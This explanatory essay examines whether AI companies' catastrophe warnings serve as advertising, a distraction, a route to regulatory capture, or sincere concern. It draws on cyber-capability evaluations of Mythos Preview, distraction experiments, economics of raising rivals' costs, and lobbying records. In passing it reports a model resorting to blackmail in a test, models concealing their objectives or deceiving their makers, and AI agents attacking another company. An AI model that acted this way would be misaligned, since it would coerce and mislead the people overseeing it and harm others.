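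Anthropic published the missing figures on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, almost all of them from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a quarter were real flaws that the model had rated too severely. Anthropic calculated that, at that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as high or critical.

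Even the smaller number is large, and some of Anthropic's partners reported similar results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Early access to a valuable tool gave these companies some reason to praise it, but announcing hundreds of nonexistent security flaws in their own products would have embarrassed them.

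The most independent test came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous model. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial system. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later.

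In February 2026 the institute estimated that AI's cyberattack abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos both "substantially exceeded" that trend, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports. Anthropic had predicted in April that such abilities would soon spread.

Bender's charge of unsubstantiated power therefore does not fit Mythos Preview, although readers had to take much of Anthropic's first announcement on trust. Serazio's argument still holds, because a true warning can advertise a product at least as well as a false one. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 for each million units of text they sent the model and $125 for each million it produced. By late May, Anthropic had also launched Claude Security, which uses a less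 powerful model to help business customers find and repair flaws. The company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it opened its most capable models to qualifying security professionals. Anthropic warned of a danger and then sold protection against it, as makers of locks and vaccines do, but this does not show that the danger was invented.

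### Whether warnings pay

A warning reveals less about a company's sincerity if warnings make money, so it matters whether they do.

The best evidence on business customers concerns Anthropic. Kahn reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win large companies as customers, because many of its steps to prevent catastrophe also made its models more reliable and easier to control. Kahn called Amodei's long essay on AI's dangers both a prophecy and a "novella-length marketing message", but added that this did not make Amodei insincere.

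Kahn's explanation supports a different theory from Serazio's. The customers Kahn describes want a model that follows instructions, so they are paying for the assurance that Anthropic handles AI responsibly, not for danger itself. The warning may help by giving them a reason to care about that assurance.

Whether a warning works as advertising also depends on the kind of danger, since a model that might disobey its owner sounds more defective than powerful. Quanta Magazine makes the related point that an AI with a will of its own would have moods and interests, and would not happily work for its owner 24 hours a day. The advertising theory therefore explains the Mythos announcement better than it explains Anthropic's report that a model had resorted to blackmail in a test.

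Evidence about investors is harder to interpret. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, September 2026), the Associated Press wrote that the companies were positioning themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Two months later, investors bought Anthropic's shares despite a prospectus that mentioned human extinction. Nobody knows whether the warning attracted any of them, because there is no way to observe how the offering would have gone without it, and investors had ordinary reasons to want shares in a leading AI company.

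Fear looks more like a liability with consumers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency. They showed AI organising a book club or helping to write a child's fan letter. If fear sold subscriptions, some of the commercials would presumably mention danger. Serazio calls AI "deeply unpopular" and argues that companies must make it seem authentic before people will accept it in their lives. OpenAI's chief revenue officer evidently didn't expect fear to sell either, since she told staff that a positive message would win.

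None of this is direct evidence. A proper test would show the same product to matched groups of buyers or investors, with a warning for only one group, and compare what they were willing to pay. Until someone runs that test, the evidence favours a modest version of the advertising claim, that a reputation for safety helps to win business customers and warnings help to build that reputation. It gives much less support to the idea that fear itself increases sales.

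### The charge of distraction

Bender's second complaint is that the companies use the warnings to tell the public to "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. On this view, a company that talks about saving humanity from a future machine is choosing to have people discuss a problem that has not happened yet instead of its current ones. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, have also argued that fear of a future superintelligence draws attention away from harms that AI companies are already causing.

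Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this argument to the Associated Press in September 2026. Shoker said that people were once again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to dangers that exist today, and that armed forces already use AI systems "to kill people". The AP's report lists other topics that are awkward for the companies, including mass surveillance, the environmental cost of data centres and hacking by the companies' own AI agents. Shoker's example shows that critics who focus on present harms can also be worried about large ones.

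A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took the same side, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes those words in order to dispute them.

The distraction argument depends on talk of catastrophe causing people to neglect other problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into steps to see whether it does. Critics say the talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. They argue that these effects draw attention and resources away from present harms.

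Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for the first effect. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and alarmed everyone else at about the same time. More investment also would not have to cause neglect of present harms, since some of the money could pay for work on them. On the second effect, they too point to the signatories of the extinction statement who had no AI company to promote. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the caution about motives that critics apply to the companies also applies to this paper.

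### An experiment on distraction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read the headlines and short opening texts of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

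As expected, the frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change in those ratings relative to the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
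|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

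A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a result seriously when its p-value is below 0.05. The researchers corrected these values for the number of hypotheses they tested, since anyone who tests dozens will find a few striking differences by luck.

Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of those is clearly more than chance. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also started out firmly believing that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Worrying about one danger from AI does not seem to make people worry less about others.

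However, Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions after a single reading, while Bender and Shoker are mainly concerned with what institutions do. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so attention to extinction can displace attention to surveillance even if every reader and legislator cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but describes the effect on political agendas, research funding and regulators as an open question.

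The companies' own publications partly show what they draw attention to. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. For each company, they searched for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and kept 25 relevant results, leaving out plain marketing. They then used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading for ways that language supports the power of those who use it.

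The documents do name some present harms. Google, for instance, lists the amplification of bias and the spread of misinformation, and the companies' lists also include bioweapons and AI that deceives its makers. De and colleagues did not measure how much space each danger received, so their study cannot show whether the catastrophic ones crowd out the rest. Their finding about accountability is more troubling. The companies describe safety as a responsibility they share with users, governments and civil society, and they write at length about preventing future harm, but they say much less about who should answer for the harm when an AI system has hurt someone.

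## The view that warnings are meant to shut out competitors

Some critics think the largest AI companies talk about catastrophe to frighten legislators into passing safety rules that those companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. If so, the warnings are a first step towards regulatory capture. This accusation is easier to check than the charge that warnings are advertising, because anyone can read a bill, see which companies it covers and find out who lobbied for it.

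### How a safety rule can hurt a rival

A law might require AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, hire an outside evaluator and protect their computers from thieves. The costs of doing this are mostly fixed, meaning they depend little on how many customers a developer has. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon costs about the same for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million.

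Fixed costs are especially hard on small developers of open-weight models. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, change and run the model without paying them. They may therefore have very little revenue to pay for testing.

The table uses invented figures for a rule that costs each developer $20 million a year.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share if the rule exempts revenue below $500 million |
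|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Medium-sized company | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Start-up | $100 million | 20% | 0 |
| Small open-weight developer | $5 million | 400% | 0 |

The large company might profit from this rule even though it has to comply. Suppose the start-up closes, half of its $100 million in revenue moves to the large company, and the large company keeps half of that as profit. The large company gains $25 million and the rule costs it $20 million, for a net gain of $5 million. With the exemption, the start-up stays open and the large company loses $20 million.

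Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compared it with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A company that raises its rivals' costs does not have to lose money first. It can also profit if the rivals survive, because they will produce less, so it can charge more or sell more. The strategy is profitable if the price the company can charge rises by more than its own average cost. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

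A fixed cost, such as an annual testing bill, is less useful for this purpose than it may seem. Competing companies tend to set prices by their marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, which a fixed cost doesn't change. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) concluded in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that the profitable rules are those that raise rivals' marginal costs. They added that a company deciding whether to enter a market looks at its average cost, which includes fixed costs. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak note that the classic theory dealt with variable costs, and they work out when raising fixed costs is profitable. A testing rule would therefore help a large AI company mainly by driving out small developers or discouraging new ones.

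Such rules often have sincere supporters too. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle used the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they get the bars' customers. Yandle, who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government and was surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. An older example is a Magna Carta provision that required all cloth woven in the realm to have the dimensions London's weavers already used.

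In the debate over AI, the professors who signed the extinction statement resemble the Baptists and the companies resemble the bootleggers, although an executive who fears AI and sells it may be both. Yandle's theory helps explain why a rule passes, but it does not show whether the rule is good. Salop and colleagues similarly argued that a regulation can benefit consumers while enriching its sponsors.

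### The critics' case

In October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

Yann LeCun made a similar charge in November 2025, when he was still Meta's chief AI scientist. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack that relied on AI, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut had expressed concern. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," LeCun told Murphy, according to Fortune (2025). LeCun thought the warning was meant to manipulate legislators into limiting open-source models. Meta stood to lose from such limits because it was publishing the weights of its Llama models.

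Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, set out the case at greater length in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Miller compared Anthropic's proposals to letting the makers of original drugs design an approval process too expensive for any generic to reach the market. Miller argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not staff a complex compliance programme. In Miller's view, businesses that now use open models would end up paying a company such as Anthropic for access. Miller also recalled that Amodei had told the Senate that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path".

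### The exchange between Sacks and Clark

The best-known dispute over regulatory capture began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said AI is "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems were starting to help build their successors.

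Sacks, then at the White House, responded on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

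Others with a stake in the dispute soon joined in. Reid Hoffman, whose venture capital firm has invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys" (Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025)). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Sacks repeated the capture argument in November on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups (a16z's *David Sacks* (2025)).

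Clark's speech is weak evidence of a plan to exclude competitors. Clark mainly asked the public to force AI companies to publish more: economic data for people worried about jobs, monitoring results for people worried about mental health, and details of misaligned systems for people worried about misalignment. He did not ask for licences or for limits on open models. Disclosure is also one of the cheaper legal requirements for a small company to meet. Sacks had a stronger case about state laws, because Anthropic had endorsed one in California five weeks earlier.

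Amodei (2025) replied on 21 October, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that the California law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because Anthropic had tens of thousands of them as customers. That argument covers start-ups that build products on Claude, but not those that train competing models, which Anthropic would have a commercial reason to discourage. The exemption is the better answer because it protects both groups.

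### Exemptions for smaller developers

The California law, SB 53, requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. In the invented example above, an exemption at $500 million removed everything the large company gained from the rule, so a company that wanted to shut out start-ups would be unlikely to propose one.

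Amodei returned to the subject on 15 August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said trusted people had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". In a post on X, Amodei rejected the idea that AI must either be concentrated through regulation or distributed widely. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

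Amodei also claimed that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited SB 53, tests that are stricter for the most capable models, and a form of pacing that would hold back the leaders while others caught up. He wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below the revenue threshold, which is a slight overstatement. Smaller companies must still publish basic information about any model above the computing threshold and report serious incidents, though few companies of that size can afford to train such a model.

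Sacks answered that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argued that developers would wait in line for approval while China imposed no such delay. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow many rules. Kahn conceded that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison has limits, because a restaurant can open without spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI would tend towards a few large companies even without regulation. Amodei makes that last point himself, and attributes the tendency to the computing power that the best models need.

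SB 53 could still put pressure on Anthropic's large rivals. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. Like London's weavers, a company gains an advantage when the law forces its competitors to adopt its practices. Anthropic instead argued that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Either motive would lead a company to support the bill, so the endorsement cannot show which one mattered more. But the competitors that SB 53 burdens are companies such as OpenAI and Google, which can easily afford to publish a report.

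### What mandatory testing would do to open-weight models

The capture argument is strongest against Anthropic's June 2026 proposals, which go well beyond disclosure. Amodei's essay that month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that the government should regulate powerful AI somewhat as it regulates aircraft. An outside body would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

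Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside the essay. Its rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Miller's ten-person start-up would therefore be exempt, though Miller does not mention the thresholds. However, the computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. Anthropic also says in the framework that it may make sense to add a threshold based on capability as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Depending on how legislators wrote it, that threshold could cover a small developer with a very capable model.

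The proposed tests would be harder for open-weight models to pass, although Amodei's essay does not mention such models. Under the framework, an agency could act if a company's models "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control on release, because users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. An evaluator could therefore reasonably pass a closed model and fail an open one with the same abilities.

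The proposed penalties would also affect open and closed models differently. If a closed model turned out to be dangerous, the agency could order the company to restrict access to it, but nobody can recall an open model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. The agency therefore has good reason to be stricter with open models before release.

Exempting start-ups from the tests would not fully protect them from these effects. Many start-ups build on open-weight models trained by much larger companies. If testing led those companies to stop publishing their best models, even an exempt start-up would have to pay for a closed one. Miller's prediction that businesses would end up paying for access is therefore more plausible than the complaint about ten-person start-ups.

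The issue became urgent in July 2026, when a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against such models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging it not to restrict them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), points out that open-source software supports most of the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign.

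Amodei explained the refusal in a post for Anthropic, writing that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies from using those models. The statement went against Anthropic's commercial interest, although it carried little risk when most of the industry opposed a ban. In the same post, Amodei supported stricter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both measures would slow Chinese competitors, and Amodei defends them on national security grounds.

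Whether the tests would be unfair to open-weight models depends on how much danger openness adds. The signatories argue that open models make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but a vaccine programme takes years. If he is right, a rule that stops some open releases would make people safer even if Anthropic profits from it, whereas if the signatories are right, it would protect Anthropic without making anyone safer. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

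Salop and colleagues' analysis can narrow such disputes. It rules out profit-seeking at rivals' expense as the explanation for a rule that could not plausibly both raise rivals' costs and bring its sponsor extra profit. That explanation can nearly be ruled out for SB 53 as far as start-ups are concerned, but not for mandatory testing, which could keep strong free models off the market. Capture therefore remains a possible motive for Anthropic's testing proposal, though the analysis doesn't show that it is the real one.

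### What the companies lobbied for

If the companies' warnings were meant to win rules that hurt small rivals, the companies should also be lobbying for those rules. The two companies that warn most loudly have taken different positions.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill (2024) | Lobbied against it | Had mixed feelings and objected to its lower size threshold |
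| SB 53 (2025) | Urged the governor not to burden start-ups, without naming the bill | Endorsed it |
| A federal law that would override state AI laws (June 2026) | Proposed one | Would accept one only if it set rigorous federal rules |
| Letter in support of open-weight models (July 2026) | Signed | Declined to sign |

OpenAI has mostly tried to avoid rules. It and others lobbied against California's SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. OpenAI also lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, Platformer reports. It had a subpoena delivered to the home of a nonprofit advocate for SB 53, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was influencing such groups. In Illinois, it backed a bill that would shield it from liability when its models caused serious harm, as long as it had not acted recklessly or intentionally and had published safety reports. Such a shield would benefit OpenAI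 but would not burden smaller competitors.

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, warned California's governor against rules that might drive start-ups out of the state. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, called the letter "filled with misleading garbage about SB 53", according to AI News. OpenAI cited the same concern for start-ups that Sacks uses against Anthropic, although the bill placed its main duties on companies of OpenAI's size.

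OpenAI proposed federal rules in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the proposal described the override of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. That same month, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal replacement (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026)). A company could prefer one national law just to avoid complying with fifty state laws. But a proposal that is detailed about removing state rules and vague about the new tests looks more like an attempt to avoid regulation than an attempt at regulatory capture.

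Anthropic's record fits the capture theory better because it has repeatedly asked for regulation. It supported California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York (RAISE) and Illinois. But it had mixed views on SB 1047, the strictest of the California bills, and says it wanted that bill to exempt more companies. A company that mainly wanted to burden small developers should have welcomed the bill's lower threshold for coverage.

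The rules passed so far are not much of a barrier to anyone. The strictest state bills failed, and the ones that became law mostly mirror what the industry already does, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. A federal executive order lets companies submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release but does not require them to. Lawyers at King & Spalding note that even a Senate bill that would make access mandatory would not require government approval before release. If the leading companies are trying to use regulation to shut out competitors, they have made little progress.

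### A slowdown as a limit on competition

According to the capture theory, large companies use the law to hurt small ones. A general slowdown in AI development raises a different worry, that the large companies could compete less with one another.

Salop and colleagues showed that a regulation can replace a secret agreement to reduce output, because it forces every company to cut back at once, which raises the price. A slowdown could similarly save the leading AI companies some of the money they spend racing each other. Amodei argues that pacing would hurt the leaders and help their challengers. That depends on whether the challengers could catch up before the limits applied to them too.

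If the heads of several companies called for a slowdown, their statements alone would be weak evidence of a secret agreement. Companies that see the same danger or face the same angry public may reach the same position independently.

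## The view that the warnings are sincere

Several executives may issue the same warning simply because they believe it. The blogger Scott Alexander made the fullest case for this explanation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), a month after Amodei called for pacing. He considers the accusations of hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues that company leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, that experts outside the industry are just as worried as those inside it, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

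Alexander is not neutral about the companies. In a later essay he opposed the idea that worried employees should quit and alert the public, and he wants to leave room for the more careful companies to race ahead, according to a critical reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). But much of his evidence is old documents that anyone can check.

### What Amodei and Altman said early on

On 27 October 2013, Amodei and four others met to argue about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on keeping superhuman AI from destroying humanity. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and had no AI product to sell. In MIRI's published transcript (2014), he takes the subject seriously but doubts much of what MIRI believed.

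Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, described an AI that seems to make people happy but actually pursues smiles, and covers the universe in smiley faces once it has the power. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because it would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to make them smile in the first place. He also suggested that many AIs that could end the world would first fail because they misunderstood it. According to MIRI's summary, he thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI. Thirteen years later, his company warned investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives.

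Amodei accepted part of MIRI's argument, agreeing that, in a mathematical sense, most possible AIs would pursue some goal with no regard for people. When Yudkowsky imagined an AI predicting that the Earth would be destroyed if anyone switched it off, Amodei replied, "If that's really true, no matter what, we should still shut it off." He and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, also thought it was fairly easy to rally people behind a safety issue. Amodei pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, worried about synthetic biology. If he believed that officials respond to warnings, he had an honest reason to keep issuing them.

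By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), he told Robert Wiblin that he saw no reason in principle why AI could not destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome, and thought a good outcome might be the most likely. He compared safety research to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the house never burns. He also said he was not trying to slow AI progress and might even be speeding it up a little.

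Alexander is wrong that Amodei gave "the exact same warnings" before he had a company. Amodei went from doubting disaster scenarios to asking the whole industry to slow down, and a critic could point out that his fears grew along with his financial interest in AI.

A summary of another discussion that month, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), suggests a more innocent explanation. Amodei said the risk would be much higher if human-level AI arrived soon, through extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling", which means building larger models with more computing power. AI has since advanced largely in this way, meeting a condition for greater worry that Amodei had named years before he co-founded Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio also became more outspoken over the same period, though neither had an AI company to promote.

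Amodei's call for pacing also has early roots. In another part of the 2017 interview, which Alexander quotes, Amodei worried about how to get AI organisations to cooperate as more joined the field. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Critics who explain pacing as a tactic for Anthropic's share sale need to explain why a similar idea was circulating in Amodei's team nine years earlier, when a more commercially minded colleague saw little use for it.

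The early evidence about Altman is weaker because he already had a commercial interest in technology when he gave his warning. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote in the post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. At the time he ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Galef's *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (2015) reports that in June he predicted that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He also said that he had recently invested in a company doing AI safety research.

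A belief that has not changed since 2013 cannot explain why warnings became louder in 2026. Several changes within a few months could: OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, AI took on more of the work of building its successors, and both companies prepared to sell shares. An executive also holds many sincere beliefs and has to choose which to emphasise. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that AI could end disease and war as well as destroy humanity. He could honestly have opened a speech with either, depending on which suited his audience.

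### Experts with no company to promote

Alexander's evidence about outside experts starts with a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues. They questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a comparable state of "permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

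The wording covers more than extinction, since a researcher who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future would also give a high number. The 10% threshold groups researchers who consider disaster unlikely with those who expect it. The result also depends on who replied. People who worry about catastrophe may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, and Alexander does not give the response rate. He guesses that the numbers would be higher today.

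The survey supports the claim that many researchers with no AI company to promote take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. But it doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because Alexander doesn't provide a comparable figure for company employees.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time and put the chance that it would destroy humanity between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year and said he regretted his life's work. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton was until he resigned. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, so his commercial interest in AI has not led him to warn about it.

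Some researchers have risked a lot of money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei on safety at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a research nonprofit and later estimated a 50% chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Some of these researchers now have a professional interest in the subject, since a nonprofit that studies AI risk needs donors who worry about AI risk, but if they had only wanted money, they would have done better to stay at the AI companies.

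The critics have interests of their own. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups who oppose regulation have promoted the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", or psychological manipulation. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are also campaigning on the other side. The critics' motives do not show that their criticism is wrong.

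When independent experts agree with the companies' warnings, the warnings are more likely to be true, but this reveals little about why executives issue them. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof is about to collapse, and two engineers with nothing to sell agree. The homeowner should worry about the roof, but still doesn't know whether the roofer would have mentioned it without a repair to sell. The engineers' opinion does make it more likely that the roofer believes the warning, since it shows that a competent person looking at the same roof would. Surveys and resignations are similarly indirect evidence that AI executives are sincere.

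### Whether a plot would make sense

Alexander also argues that the alleged plots would be too foolish for a company to attempt. Warnings hurt a company by frightening voters, helping legislators who want strict rules and giving lawyers something to quote after an accident. A company that wants to look powerful can publish impressive test scores instead, and one that wants protection from competitors can cite national security.

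Critics can reply that regulation has benefited established companies before. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a newspaper column, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. But an AI company that hopes to benefit from regulation must first frighten legislators into creating a strong agency. It cannot know who will run that agency or which companies it will restrain, and the most capable models are an obvious place for the agency to start.

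A strategy that would be foolish for the whole industry can still make sense for one company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning earns one company $300 million in extra profit but causes $1 billion of damage through public hostility and new rules, spread evenly over five companies, including the one that issued it. That company's share of the damage is $200 million, so it comes out $100 million ahead, while the industry as a whole loses $700 million. Rivals would then have reason to complain, as OpenAI's Altman did when he spoke of "fear-based marketing".

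Critics seldom mention that the warnings help companies recruit. If half of AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe, a company that shares their concern can hire people who would refuse to work for one that ridicules it. But employees see how a company behaves in private, and some resign publicly when they are disappointed, so a company that only pretends to care will find this advantage harder to keep.

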